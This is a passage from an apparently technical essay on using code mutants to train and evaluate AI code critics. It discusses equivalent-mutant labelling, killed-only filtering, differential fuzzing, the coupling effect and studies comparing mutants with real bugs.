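These numbers should be treated with caution. The models date from 2020 to 2024, none was a reasoning model, and the prompts left no room to work through the code before answering, so the prompting results are weak evidence about current models. The fine-tuned models also had an advantage. The Java pairs come from just 328 methods, and the team split them at random by pair, so many methods must have mutants in both the training and test halves. The results therefore don't show how well these models would judge mutants of unfamiliar code. Five in six of the C pairs are also equivalent, a far higher share than in a normal batch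 of mutants.

The mistakes are more informative than the averages. The first author sorted 129 of them into six kinds:

| What the model misjudged | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Language rules, mostly the side effects of `++` and `--` | 37 |
| Comparisons that overlap, such as `>=` and `==` | 33 |
| Facts established earlier in the method | 32 |
| Different calculations with the same result | 19 |
| Opposite comparisons, such as `>=` and `<` | 4 |
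| Mirrored comparisons, such as `>=` and `<=` | 4 |

One C program for avoiding aircraft collisions checks that the vertical separation is at least a minimum value. The mutant checks that it equals the minimum. The model judged the two equivalent, although the mutant's condition fails for every larger separation. A trainer who trusted this judgment would label a serious fault as correct code and teach the critic to make the same mistake. Critics should learn to catch faults like this one, where the wrong comparison agrees with the right one for some values.

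Meta's system has its own judge, an agent that labels each mutant "equivalent", "not equivalent" or "unsure". It handles only mutants that compile and pass the existing tests, which were 9,095 of the 31,677 the system generated. A quarter of those had the same text as the original program, so a plain comparison removed them.

The engineers checked 381 mutants by hand and found that 137 were equivalent. The judge's "equivalent" labels were right 97% of the time, but they covered only 44% of the equivalent mutants. Counting "unsure" as "equivalent" raised recall to just 47% and cut precision to 79%. Of the 277 mutants the judge labeled non-equivalent, 72 (26%) were equivalent.

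Most of these errors occurred because comments misled the judge. In 93 of the 381 mutants, the model meant to introduce a fault had only added a comment, sometimes one announcing a bug that the code didn't contain. When the engineers stripped comments and removed identical programs before judging, precision was 95% and recall was 96%. They warn against crediting the judge with these scores, since most of the mutants were obviously different from the original or obviously the same. Such comments are also a hazard for a critic, which can read the label from them instead of examining the code.

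Meta could tolerate low recall from its judge, because when the judge misses an equivalent mutant, the system wastes some computing time trying to kill it. Wrongly classifying a mutant as equivalent loses the company a possible test. For a trainer who labels survivors, recall matters more than precision, because each equivalent mutant that the judge misses becomes correct code labeled "faulty".

### What wrong labels do to a critic

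Suppose a tool makes 1,000 mutants from correct programs, the tests kill 850, and of the 150 survivors, 80 are equivalent and 70 are faulty. An equivalence rate of 8% of all mutants is high for a modern Java tool but well within the published range.

Labeling all 1,000 mutants "faulty" mislabels the 80 equivalent ones. A perfect critic flags only the other 920, so it agrees with the labels 92% of the time, while a critic that flags every mutant agrees 100% of the time. Using these labels as training rewards teaches the critic to invent faults in correct programs, which raises its false alarm rate.

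With 30 equivalent mutants instead of 80, the ceiling would be 97%. That would still complicate comparisons between good critics, because a critic that scores 98% on the mutants must be worse in some respect than one that scores 97%.

Labelling the survivors "correct" fixes the labels of the 80 equivalent mutants but mislabels the 70 faulty ones, so a perfect critic now agrees with the labels only 93% of the time. It also penalises the critic for noticing faults that the tests missed.

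The usual solution is to keep only killed mutants, as *SWE-Hub* and *Honesty Is a Race* do. If the reference programs are correct and the tests use permitted inputs, all 850 remaining labels are right. However, this also discards the 70 faulty survivors. They are only 7.6% of the faulty mutants, but they are a biased sample because the tests miss all of them. A programmer most needs a critic for these faults, since running the tests would reveal the other 850.

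Suppose the only tests for `largest`, the running example, are `[1, 2, 3]` and `[4]`. The mutant that skips the second number survives both tests, and so does the one that replaces greater-than with greater-or-equal. Killed-only filtering discards both mutants, although the first is faulty and only the second is equivalent to the original.

The filter also distorts measurement. If a critic catches 90% of the killed mutants and 30% of the faulty survivors, a killed-only test set gives it a catch rate of 90%. Its true rate on all 920 faulty mutants is 85%. The gap grows as the test suite gets weaker, because more faulty mutants survive and are left out of the test set.

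### When the survivors are mostly faulty

The loss from killed-only filtering depends on how many surviving mutants contain real faults, and when language models write the mutants, most survivors can be faulty. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to write mutants for 542 short Python problems from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks. Each model received the problem, a correct solution and the benchmark's few basic tests, and had to write a subtly faulty version of the solution that still passed those tests. The researchers then ran the mutants against EvalPlus, an extension with 80 times as many tests as HumanEval and 35 times as many as MBPP.

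The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was shown the basic tests and produced a mutant that passed them but failed an extended test for 88% of the HumanEval problems and 79% of the MBPP problems. Without them, the rates were 12% and 23%, and most of its mutants failed a basic test. A filter that keeps only mutants that fail a basic test would therefore discard nearly all the mutants the model produced when it could see those tests, including every successful one.

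That left 65 mutants that passed the extended tests. One of the researchers examined them and judged that only 9 were equivalent. Another 49 had serious edge-case faults that the extended tests missed, and 7 relied on a gap in the task description. Treating a pass on a very large test suite as proof of equivalence would have mislabeled most of this group.

Three of the nine equivalent mutants differed from the original code only on inputs outside the specification, for example by giving wrong results on negative numbers when the task allowed only positive ones. Five computed the same result another way, and one had only a cosmetic change.

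The 7 ambiguous mutants show a limit of the formal definition, since a difference from the reference program proves a fault only where the specification determines the output. One problem is to write a function that merges three dictionaries, but its specification doesn't define which value to keep when a key appears more than once. The reference program keeps one value and the mutant keeps another, so they differ on a permitted input, yet neither breaks the specification.

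Deciding whether a mutant has a real fault or the task is ambiguous is partly a matter of judgement. One of the 49 mutants counts how often one string occurs in another and goes wrong when the string to find is empty. The researcher called this a gap in the tests, but another reader might say that the task never defined the answer for that case. Only one person sorted the mutants, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree.

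The split of 9 to 49 doesn't apply to mutants made by fixed rules. Gemini was instructed to create a fault on valid inputs and had access to the tests its mutants had to pass. An operator that changes a sign makes the same edit whether or not it causes a fault, so the higher shares of equivalent mutants among survivors in the Java studies are a better guide for rule-based mutants.

### Choosing a remedy

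Stronger tests recover many of the faults that a killed-only filter would discard. Kiele and colleagues also ran mutmut, the rule-based Python tool, on the same problems. 697 of its mutants passed the basic tests, but the extended tests caught 321 of these (46%), proving them faulty. Nobody classified the remaining 376, so it is unknown how many more faults a better suite would find.

Writing good tests takes effort, but a trainer with a reference program can have a computer do much of the work. *Differential fuzzing* runs two programs on a large number of generated inputs and looks for a difference:

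```python
def search(reference, mutant, tries=100_000):
    for _ in range(tries):
        x = random_permitted_input()
        if reference(x) != mutant(x):
            return "faulty", x
    return "undecided", None
```

The reference program supplies the expected result, so nobody has to write one for each test. Any input that makes the mutant behave differently is a counterexample, which the trainer can use to check the critic's explanation. A practical version needs a time limit and must treat a crash as a result. The method works best on self-contained functions, because valid inputs are much harder to generate for code that depends on a database or a network.

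The reliability of the labels depends on the input generator. If it produces negative counts for the shop that only counts what is on its shelves, the correct `in_stock` mutant will be labelled faulty. If it never produces an empty string, it will miss faults that only an empty string reveals, so it should deliberately include such edge cases.

Random search can also simply be unlucky. If a mutant differs from the reference program on a share q of the generated inputs, the chance that N independent tries all miss the difference is

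(1 − q)ᴺ.

With 100,000 tries, a fault that shows on one input in 10,000 has about a 0.005% chance of going undetected, but a fault that shows on one input in a million has a 90% chance. This is why the function above returns "undecided" when it finds nothing.

An "undecided" class lets the trainer avoid guessing. A mutant counts as faulty if there is a valid counterexample, as correct if there is a proof that it is equivalent, and as undecided otherwise. The trainer leaves undecided mutants out of training and scoring, or pays an expert to judge a few. A language model can help choose which ones to send to the expert, but given the error rates above, its judgement shouldn't count as a proof.

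Suppose that in the hypothetical case, stronger tests and fuzzing expose 50 of the 70 faulty survivors, and compilers and static analysis prove 25 of the 80 equivalent ones. The options then compare as follows:

| Treatment of the 1,000 mutants | Labels kept | Wrong labels | Faulty mutants discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label all of them faulty | 1,000 | 80 | 0 |
| Label survivors correct | 1,000 | 70 | 0 |
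| Keep only killed mutants | 850 | 0 | 70 |
| Search for faults, prove equivalence, leave the rest undecided | 925 | 0 | 20 |

The 20 faults still missing are the hardest to trigger, so some of the bias remains. The 25 proven equivalent mutants are also useful because, with the label "correct", they give a critic examples of unusual code that isn't faulty. In a set of only killed mutants, every mutated program is faulty, so a critic can learn to flag whatever looks slightly unusual, such as greater-or-equal in a loop that finds a maximum.

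## What the coupling effect says about tests and about critics

A rule-based mutant usually has one wrong sign, constant or variable, while a natural fault can take dozens of changed lines to repair. Testers accept this mismatch because of the coupling effect, by which tests that catch simple faults should also catch most complex ones. A trainer might hope that a critic that learns to catch small mutants will likewise catch larger faults. Whether that hope is justified depends on why the effect holds for tests.

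### The claim and an exception to it

Let Mₖ be the set of non-equivalent mutants that differ from the reference program by k changes, and K(T, Mₖ) the share of them that a test suite T kills. The coupling effect is the claim that

if K(T, M₁) = 1, then K(T, Mₖ) ≈ 1 for k = 2, 3, and so on.

The sign is "approximately equal" because two faults can *mask* each other, meaning that code with both faults passes a test that code with either one alone would fail. The function below checks whether a student passes an exam, given a score and a bonus, both non-negative integers.

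```python
def passes(score, bonus):
    total = score + bonus
    return total >= 50
```

One mutant subtracts the bonus instead of adding it, and another replaces greater-or-equal with less-than. The table shows what these two mutants, and a double mutant with both changes, return on two tests.

| Score and bonus | Reference | Minus | Less-than | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 20 | True | False | False | True |
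| 40 and 9 | False | False | True | True |

A suite containing only the test with 60 and 20 would kill both single mutants but not the double mutant, because the subtraction gives 40 and the reversed comparison then accepts that result.

However, that suite doesn't kill all the simple mutants. A constant operator can also change 50 to 49. This mutant differs from the reference program only when the total is exactly 49, so any suite that kills it must include a test with that total, such as 40 and 9. The reference program returns False on every such test, but the double mutant returns True, because subtracting a non-negative bonus leaves at most 49, which is below 50. So every suite that kills all the simple mutants of `passes` also kills this double mutant, as the coupling effect predicts, although nobody wrote a test for it.

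### Experiments with combined mutants

DeMillo and colleagues gave some evidence for the coupling effect in the founding paper, where their tests killed all of the more than 22,000 higher-order mutants they selected. Offutt studied the effect directly in papers from 1989 and 1992, and concluded that testing for simple faults also implicitly tests for more complicated ones. According to Gopinath, Jensen and Groce's summary of this early work in *The Theory of Composite Faults*, tests made for single mutants killed up to 99% of all double mutants and 99% of a sample of triple mutants.

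Double mutants combine the same small edits, so these experiments don't show that the tests would catch a natural fault. Offutt therefore distinguished the *mutation coupling effect*, which concerns mutants with several changes, from the *general coupling effect*, which concerns complex faults of any kind. The early experiments support only the mutation coupling effect, but a tester looking for natural faults relies on the general one.

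### Why masking should be rare

The theory begins with a program that applies a function g to its input and then a function h to the result. In `passes`, g is the addition and h is the comparison. A fault in g sends a wrong value to h. A fault in h masks the fault in g if the faulty h turns that wrong value into the output the correct program would have given.

Suppose h accepts m different values and can return n different outputs. There are nᵐ possible functions of this kind, because each of the m inputs can go with any of the n outputs. For masking to occur on a given test, the output for one particular input has to be the correct one, while the other m − 1 inputs can have any output. That leaves nᵐ⁻¹ functions. If the faulty h is equally likely to be any function, the chance of masking is

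nᵐ⁻¹ / nᵐ = 1/n.

In `passes`, h can return only True or False, so the chance is one half. If h returned a 32-bit integer, the chance would be about one in four billion. More tests also lower the chance. If r tests send r different wrong values to h, it masks all of them with probability 1/nʳ.

K. S. How Tai Wah had earlier reached a similar result with a narrower model. As Gopinath and colleagues describe it, the model treats a program as a chain of functions, each of which permutes the same n values. About 1/n of the faulty versions survive one test, and about 1/n² survive two. Wah also found that minimizing a test suite makes it more likely to miss masked faults, as in the one-test suite for `passes`.

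The two theories differ on large programs. In Wah's model, the coupling effect weakens as the chain grows and becomes unreliable when q approaches n. Gopinath and colleagues treat each correct function as part of the faulty one beside it, so the average rate of masking stays at 1/n however long the chain is.

Both calculations assume that all faulty functions are equally likely, which is unrealistic. A programmer who makes a mistake in a sorting routine doesn't usually produce a random shuffle. Gopinath and colleagues argue that realistic faults should make masking even rarer, because a slightly wrong h gives the same output as the correct h for most inputs, and the test has already shown that the correct h lets the error from g through. They acknowledge that this needs checking against real code.

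There are proofs for faults in logical expressions. Okun, Black and Yesha (2004) showed that masking doesn't occur for some important classes of these faults when the expression uses only certain Boolean operators. Gopinath and colleagues credit Kapoor's *Formal analysis of coupling hypothesis for logical faults* (2006) with proving that the coupling effect exists for logical faults.

The 1/n theory has a more important gap for natural faults, because it covers only those that separate into a fault in g and a fault in h. Gopinath and colleagues give the example of a function that swaps two values with `x, y = y, x`. If a programmer writes `x, y = x, y`, two names are wrong, but no division of the function puts one mistake in each half. They call this a *strong interaction* and treat the result as a new fault. A programmer who chose the wrong algorithm may also have made one large mistake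 that doesn't break down into small ones, in which case the theory gives no reason to expect tests for small mistakes to catch it.

### Combining faults from real projects

To test the theory, Gopinath and colleagues used the histories of 25 Apache Java libraries. They reversed past changes one at a time in the latest version and kept the reversals that made a test fail. They then combined these at random into 1,126 pairs and compared the tests that failed on each fault alone with those that failed on the pair. They estimated that 99.9% of the tests that failed on a fault alone still failed when the faults were combined.

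In one library, Commons Math, they also combined as many as 64 reversals. Separately, the faults in these groups made an average of 220 tests fail. Combining the faults made an average of 3 of those tests pass and about 2 other tests fail for the first time.

Gopinath and colleagues call this the first confirmation of the general coupling effect, but random pairing makes masking look rarer than it might otherwise be. Two changes drawn from the history of a large library will often affect unrelated functions, and a fault can't mask another on a test that never runs it. The estimate also comes from a regression in which faults that break many tests have the most influence. In one library, BeanUtils, two-thirds of the tests that failed on the separate faults passed on the combination. The experiment is good evidence that faults scattered through a large program rarely mask each other, but weaker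 evidence about two mistakes in the same short function, which a critic would often encounter.

### Whether real faults have coupled mutants

Other research starts with a fault that has already been fixed and looks for a mutant that behaves like it under test. A mutant is a *coupled mutant* if the tests that reveal a given real fault kill it and no other tests in the suite do.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 faults from five open-source Java programs with 321,000 lines of code. They started with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes and discarded those whose faults they couldn't reproduce or separate from other edits. For each fault, they built pairs of test suites that differed by one test, so that only one suite in each pair revealed the fault. They then made mutants of the repaired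 classes and checked whether the revealing suite killed any that the other suite did not.

Mutants were coupled to 73% of the faults. Part of this is due to *coverage*, the share of the code that the tests run, because a test that reaches new lines will usually kill some mutants there. Of the 480 revealing tests, 222 increased coverage, and 94% of these killed additional mutants. When coverage stayed the same, only 59% did, and the average gain was 2 mutants instead of 28. Changing relational or logical operators and deleting statements produced coupled mutants more often than the other mutations did.

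Just and colleagues examined the 95 faults without a coupled mutant by hand.

| Fault without a coupled mutant | Number | What could produce a suitable mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or oversimplified algorithm | 37 | No obvious operator |
| Missing `return`, `break` or similar statement | 12 | Stronger deletion operator |
| Extra code that should not be there | 7 | No obvious operator |
| Two arguments of the same type swapped | 6 | Stronger operator |
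| Call that omits an argument | 5 | Stronger operator |
| Wrong but related method of the same program | 5 | No obvious operator |
| Missing call that processes a value, such as escaping text | 4 | New operator |
| Safeguard present elsewhere but not used here | 4 | No obvious operator |
| Overflow, underflow or an undefined number | 4 | No obvious operator |
| Broken rule for using a library | 3 | No obvious operator |
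| One particular wrong constant | 3 | No obvious operator |
| Other | 5 | Stronger or new operator |

Better operators could therefore help with 32 of these faults, but simple rules seem unable to imitate the other 63, which make up 17% to 18% of the whole collection. In one example, the code multiplied two numbers and compared the product with zero to check whether either number was zero. The product can be zero even when neither number is, and a test that exposes this won't necessarily kill any nearby mutant that the other tests missed.

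Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) with 1,502 high-priority bugs at Google, in C++, Java, Python and Go. The typical fix affected about 46 lines in three files. They mutated the lines each fix affected, producing almost 400,000 mutants, and found coupled mutants for 1,043 of the bugs, or 70%. They then inspected 50 of the remaining bugs. Fourteen needed a stronger operator and 13 needed a new one, often to replace one variable or function name with another. The other 23 had no suitable operator. They conclude that mutation testing can guide tests of whether code implements an algorithm correctly, but not of whether it is the right algorithm.

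The agreement between 73% and 70% is encouraging, since the programs, languages and operators differed. But the rate depends on the tool. In *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches*, Kim, Park and Yoo (2023) inserted bugs with a program that normally repairs them, and obtained 14% more couplings than with PIT and 3% more than with Major.

Neither rate measures how likely a suite that kills all the mutants is to reveal a real fault. The studies started with tests that reveal the fault and checked whether those tests also kill a mutant, but a tester starts with the mutant. Suppose a faulty version of `passes` ignores the bonus whenever the score is below 30. A test with a score of 25 and a bonus of 30 reveals this fault and also kills the mutant that subtracts the bonus. If no other test in the suite uses a bonus, the mutant is coupled to the fault. But a tester who sees that mutant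 survive could also kill it with a score of 60 and a bonus of 20, and this test would miss the fault.

### The objection about suite size

Just and colleagues also asked whether test suites that kill more mutants find more real faults. They automatically generated about 35,000 suites and usually found a moderate or strong correlation. For 182 of the 194 faults they could use, the suites that revealed the fault had significantly higher mutation scores than those that missed it, even when they counted only mutants in code that both suites ran.

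Papadakis and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, argue that such correlations come largely from the size of the suites. Almost any added test gives a suite another chance to kill a mutant and to reveal a fault. If a researcher pools small and large suites, mutation scores and fault detection will rise together even if mutants and real faults have nothing else in common. When Papadakis and colleagues compared suites of equal size, using real faults in C and Java programs, the correlations were weak. In the earlier experiment, Just and colleagues controlled for coverage but not for the number of tests, and their average suite size ranged from 21 tests to almost 48,000, depending on the tool and its settings.

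Papadakis and colleagues found that the test suites with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more faults than random suites of the same size, even though the correlation between mutation score and fault detection was weak over the whole range of scores. They don't conclude that mutants are useless.

Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, dispute that test suite size is a confounding variable. A confounder would have to influence both the mutation score and the faults found, without being a result of either. In practice, a tester sees a surviving mutant and adds a test to kill it, so the suite grows because of the mutants. Holding size fixed therefore removes part of the benefit the experiment is supposed to measure.

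The objection applies less to the 73% figure, because it comes from pairs of suites that differ by a single test. In some pairs the developer had added the test that reveals the fault, and in others they had strengthened an existing test, which leaves the number of tests unchanged. Just and colleagues found no significant association between adding a test and raising the mutation score. The evidence is therefore stronger for using mutants to find gaps in a suite than for using the mutation score to predict how many real faults the suite will catch.

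### A critic that only reads

None of these studies tested a critic, so extending the coupling effect to critics is an inference from how the effect works. The effect concerns a fixed set of inputs on which a computer runs each program. If a test fails because of one fault, it will still fail when a second fault is added, unless the second fault happens to restore the correct output. The tester doesn't have to understand either fault, because running the program carries the error through to the output.

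For a suite of r tests, Shin and Bae describe a program by a list of r zeros and ones, with a 1 for each test on which it behaves differently from the reference program. The suite's result depends only on this list, so two programs with the same list get the same result even if their text has little in common. A critic that only reads code bases its judgement on the text, and how it judges one program puts no logical limit on how it judges another.

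A critic can catch every simple mutant and still miss complex faults. Suppose a critic stores a copy of each reference program and flags a program only if it differs from the copy by exactly one word or sign. It catches every mutant that changes one word or sign, but misses every mutant that changes two and every wrong algorithm. A test suite for `passes` can't fail in this way, because any suite that kills the simple mutants must include a test that also exposes the double mutant.

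A real critic would be less absurd, but training could still teach it to spot too narrow a range of flaws. At Google, Petrović and colleagues found that in more than 90% of lines with several mutants, the tests killed either all of them or none. A test that runs the line with a suitable input tends to expose any flaw in it. This doesn't carry over to a critic, which could spot `total < 50` and miss `total > 50`, because the second looks much more like the correct line and fails only when the total is exactly 50.

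Masking also affects a critic that reads the code differently from the way it affects tests. If the critic has an independent 70% chance of noticing each of two suspicious edits, it has a 91% chance of noticing at least one. It could therefore do better on double mutants than on single ones, even where the faults mask each other on most tests. That would be a poor reason to expect success with natural faults, because code that handles the wrong set of cases may have no line that looks suspicious.

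The same habit can cause false alarms. Swapping the two sides of `total >= 50` gives `50 >= total`, and reversing the sign gives `total <= 50`. Both are wrong, but making both edits gives `50 <= total`, which is correct. This version passes any test suite whose expected results are correct, but a critic that has learned to flag either edit may still flag it. The coupling effect doesn't address false alarms, and a version of it holds trivially for a critic that flags every program.

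### A critic that writes tests

A critic that supports its judgement with a counterexample is more like a test suite, because someone can run the program on that input. But the critic chooses a new input for each program, whereas the coupling effect applies to a fixed set of tests.

Suppose a critic reads three mutants of `largest`, the earlier function that returns the largest number in a list. It offers `[3, 7, 5]` for the mutant with less-than, `[1, 3, 2]` for the one that skips the second number, and `[3, 1, 2]` for the one that ignores the first. All three inputs are correct counterexamples. The critic then reads the double mutant that returns the larger of the first and last numbers and offers `[9, 2, 4]`. The program correctly returns 9, so the critic has failed to show the fault despite its success with the single mutants.

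If the trainer had kept the first three inputs, two of them would have exposed the double mutant, which returns 5 for `[3, 7, 5]` and 2 for `[1, 3, 2]`. The critic had already written tests that could catch the fault, so it didn't have to recognise it. Once someone keeps the inputs and runs all of them on every new program for the task, they are an ordinary test suite, and the evidence about the coupling effect applies to them.

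The procedure is simple:

1. Give the critic many simple mutants of one reference program and ask for a failing input for each.
2. Run each input on the mutant and the reference program, and keep it if it is permitted and the outputs differ.
3. Run every kept input on each new program written for the same task.

Wah's warning about minimal suites suggests keeping more than one input per mutant. Inputs for small functions take little storage, and an input that seems redundant for single mutants may be the one that exposes two faults that mask each other on the other inputs.

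This works best when many programs attempt the same task, as when a language model writes a hundred solutions to one problem. Inputs collected for `largest` don't help test `passes`, so a critic starts each new task with an empty collection. Each input also needs a known correct output. During training, the reference program supplies it. Ordinary code review usually has no reference program, so the critic would have to work out the expected output from the specification, and it can make mistakes in doing so.

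If reusing a critic's collected tests catches 95% of a set of complex faults, that figure measures the whole collection of tests. The critic that wrote them might catch far fewer when it reads each program on its own, so measuring how well it reads requires a separate evaluation.

### The case for a shared skill

There is still a serious argument that a critic which catches simple mutants will also catch complex faults. The imaginary critic with stored copies succeeds only on programs it has seen. Suppose instead that a critic catches nearly all the simple mutants in thousands of unfamiliar programs with uninformative identifiers, and rarely raises false alarms. It is hard to see how it could do this by recognising suspicious patterns, because the same pattern can be right in one program and wrong in another. Most plausibly, it would be tracing what the code does by choosing an input and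 following the values through to the result.

Such a critic would trace the code as if running tests on it. To detect the mutant of `largest` that skips the second number, it has to work out which numbers the loop visits and compare that with the task. The same tracing would show that the double mutant visits only the first number and that the middle of the list never matters. If both judgements depend on tracing, training on simple mutants could improve that skill, and the benefit should extend to faults that no mutation operator can produce.

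The argument depends on the mutants being hard to catch without tracing the code. If names such as `largest` and `best` reveal the fault, a critic can score well without tracing anything. Simple mutants may also be too easy for a critic that does trace. Suppose it follows each step correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. It would trace 10 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37% of the time. A computer running a test doesn't make these tracing errors. Even a critic that traces perfectly has to think of an input that reveals the fault, and for a complex fault that may be an unusual combination of values.

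Researchers could test for a shared skill. A critic that has it should correctly predict the outputs of faulty programs, even when each line looks normal. It should catch `total > 50` in `passes` almost as often as `total < 50`, provided it tries a total of 50. When training on mutants improves its catch rate on complex faults, its predictions of what code returns should improve too. If its catch rate on mutants rises while those predictions stay poor, the critic has probably learned to recognise the edits.

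## How far mutants resemble real faults

It may not matter much whether training faults look natural if the critic learns to trace what code does. But a critic that learns to spot certain edits will miss natural faults that look different. In mutation testing, the competent programmer hypothesis is a reason to expect mutants to resemble real faults, and researchers have checked it against real bugs.

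### Two readings of the hypothesis

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward stated the competent programmer hypothesis in 1978, describing an advantage that programmers have and almost never exploit: "they create programs that are close to being correct!" *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* notes that DeMillo and his colleagues gave no proof. It is also not obvious what "close" should mean, and later researchers have measured it in two ways.

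On the *textual reading*, a small edit would make the faulty program correct. On the *behavioural reading*, the faulty program fails much the same tests as a program with a small edit, whatever its text looks like. The two can come apart, as in this attempt at `largest`, the function that should return the largest number in a list:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[0]
```

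`sorted` puts the numbers in ascending order, so the function returns the smallest one. The mutant that replaces greater-than with less-than also returns the smallest number, so any test that catches one catches the other. A tester can therefore use the mutant as a stand-in for this fault. But a critic that has learned to look for a reversed comparison sign won't find one in this function.

The textual reading has a strong and a weak form. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, in *Mutations* (2014), describe the strong form as the claim that a whole program starts out nearly correct, and consider it fairly obviously wrong for large programs. They argue that mutation testing needs only the weak form, which is the claim that each individual fault is small.

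*Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults* notes that methods for imitating real faults are mostly evaluated with textual measures, such as the number of tokens changed, and questions whether these measures are suitable for assessing tests. These measures are more relevant to a critic that reads code.

### Whether real faults behave like mutants

*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared mutants with real faults in Space, a C program of about 5,900 lines from the European Space Agency. The program came with 38 faults found during testing and use, a version with all of them corrected, and a pool of 13,585 tests. Andrews and colleagues mutated the program by changing integer constants, swapping operators, negating conditions and deleting statements, and ran about a tenth of the mutants. They drew 5,000 random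 suites of 100 tests and calculated the share of mutants and of real faults that each suite caught. The median suite caught 75% of the mutants and 76% of the faults.

They repeated the exercise with seven small programs containing faults that ten people had invented and tried to make realistic. The test suites caught these faults 6 to 34 percentage points less often than they caught mutants, depending on the program. Selection probably explains much of the gap, because the people who assembled the collection had discarded 38% of the proposed faults for being caught by too many tests and 18% for being caught by too few. Faults invented by experienced engineers are therefore not necessarily better stand-ins for real faults than mutants are.

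The result for Space supports the behavioural reading, but Gopinath and colleagues find it unconvincing because it comes from a single program. They also cite later work by Namin and colleagues, which used different operators and found only a weak correlation between mutants and real faults. Equal averages are also weak evidence of resemblance, because a set of mutants can be as hard to catch as a set of real faults even if different tests catch them. Just and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they matched mutants and faults test by test, and found that 73% of real faults have a coupled mutant.

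### How large real fixes are

The first count of faults by textual size covered 296 errors in the typesetting program TeX. According to Gopinath and colleagues, only 21% of them were confined to a single token, meaning one name, number or sign.

Gopinath and colleagues extended the count to more than 5,000 open-source projects in C, Java, Python and Haskell. They removed comments, standardised the layout of the code and compared successive versions token by token. They trained a classifier on 4,000 hand-labelled changes to pick out bug fixes, and it was right about 79% of the time.

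About a quarter of the bug fixes in C changed the code in only one place, compared with three in ten in Java and about half in Python and Haskell. Even these one-place fixes changed an average of 3.1 to 3.9 tokens, depending on the language, whereas a traditional mutation operator usually changes one. The table shows what these fixes did, as a percentage of one-place fixes in each language.

| What the fix did | C | Java | Python |
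|---|---|---|---|
| Added code that no operator accounts for | 29.9 | 33.1 | 26.6 |
| Replaced code in a way that no operator accounts for | 21.7 | 19.0 | 28.1 |
| Replaced one variable with another | 15.9 | 18.4 | 14.7 |
| Removed code that no operator accounts for | 12.2 | 13.1 | 11.3 |
| Changed a constant | 11.9 | 10.8 | 14.2 |
| Exchanged a constant and a variable | 5.4 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Added or removed a negation | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
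| Added or removed a step of one | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Replaced one binary operator with another | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Swapping one operator for another, the most familiar kind of mutation, matches less than 1% of these fixes. Wrong variables and constants are far more common, but PIT's default operators never replace one variable with another. Training a critic on operator swaps would mostly give it examples of faults that programmers rarely have to fix.

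A mutation introduces a fault and a fix removes one, so when a fix adds code, the fault was missing code. A tool can imitate this kind of fault by deleting something from a correct program. Deletion operators are therefore more useful for training a critic than their minor role in most tools suggests. An earlier study of C projects, which Gopinath and colleagues cite, attributed an even larger share of faults, 64%, to missing code.

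These percentages are rough because the classifier mislabels about a fifth of changes and programmers often mix unrelated edits into a fix. Committed fixes also leave out mistakes that programmers correct before committing, and a reversed sign may be the sort of mistake that a first run exposes. A critic that reads unfinished code could therefore encounter more reversed signs.

### Rebuilding real bugs from mutations

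A fix of four tokens might still be four ordinary mutations. To find out, *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* starts from the fixed version of a file and tries to turn it back into the faulty version using mutation operators alone. The search looks for a sequence of mutations m₁, m₂, …, mₖ such that

mₖ(… m₂(m₁(fixed)) …) = faulty,

where both versions are syntax trees, so layout and comments don't count. The number k says how many small mistakes the programmer would have had to make.

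There are far too many sequences to try them all, so the researchers used A*, a search method that always extends the most promising candidate. Here, that was the candidate with the lowest sum of mutations used so far and estimated edits still needed. GumTree, a tool that compares syntax trees, provided the estimate.

They applied this to 397 bugs from five Java projects. Some bugs affected several files, so there were 471 file changes to rebuild. PIT's eleven default operators fully rebuilt 14 of them, or 3%, each with a single mutation. The researchers then added five operators, which could delete any method call, replace a constant or returned value with any other value, and replace any name with another valid one. This raised the total to 27, or 6%, with sequences of up to four mutations. For roughly another 70% of the changes, the search covered part of the distance, usually between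 50% and 70%.

The mutation operators the search applied are consistent with the token counts. With the larger set, it deleted method calls 1,603 times and replaced names 254 times, but swapped arithmetic operators only 3 times.

Most attempts failed because the faulty version contained something that the fixed version did not. Operators can easily delete or swap code that is already in a program, but they have no good way to choose what to add. Even a change as small as returning `name.lower()` instead of `name` would require an operator to choose `lower` from all the methods in the language and the project, and put it in the right place. Adding a faulty `if` block poses the same problem.

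The researchers still believe the hypothesis holds. They assumed that each partial sequence was half complete, doubled its length, and estimated that 40% of the bugs would need at most 4 mutations, 60% at most 10, and 80% at most 20. This estimate omits the changes on which the search made no progress, about a fifth of the total. It also counts the missing edits as mutations, although the operators couldn't make most of them. A fault that takes 20 mutations to produce is also too large to call a slip. The researchers acknowledge that they would draw the opposite conclusion from the same data if they read "close" strictly.

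This evidence suggests that the faults programmers introduce are often fairly small, but that mutation operators rarely reproduce them exactly. This is a concern for anyone training a critic on mutants, because the critic might learn to recognize the operators' changes rather than real faults.

### When the author is a language model

These measurements all concern code written by people. The hypothesis is less secure for language models, partly because a programmer has usually run and revised the code before anyone reviews it, whereas a model that writes its answer in one pass has not. A coding agent that runs the tests and tries again is more like the programmer. Closeness may therefore depend as much on whether the code was run and revised as on who wrote it.

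It also depends on which correct program one measures from. The faulty function that returns `sorted(numbers)[0]` shares almost no text with the reference program, but changing the index to −1 makes it correct. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) supplies a definition that takes care of this. A *minimal correction* of a faulty program B is a set of line edits E that solves

minimise |E| such that B with the edits E passes all its tests.

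By this measure, the sorting version is one line away from correct.

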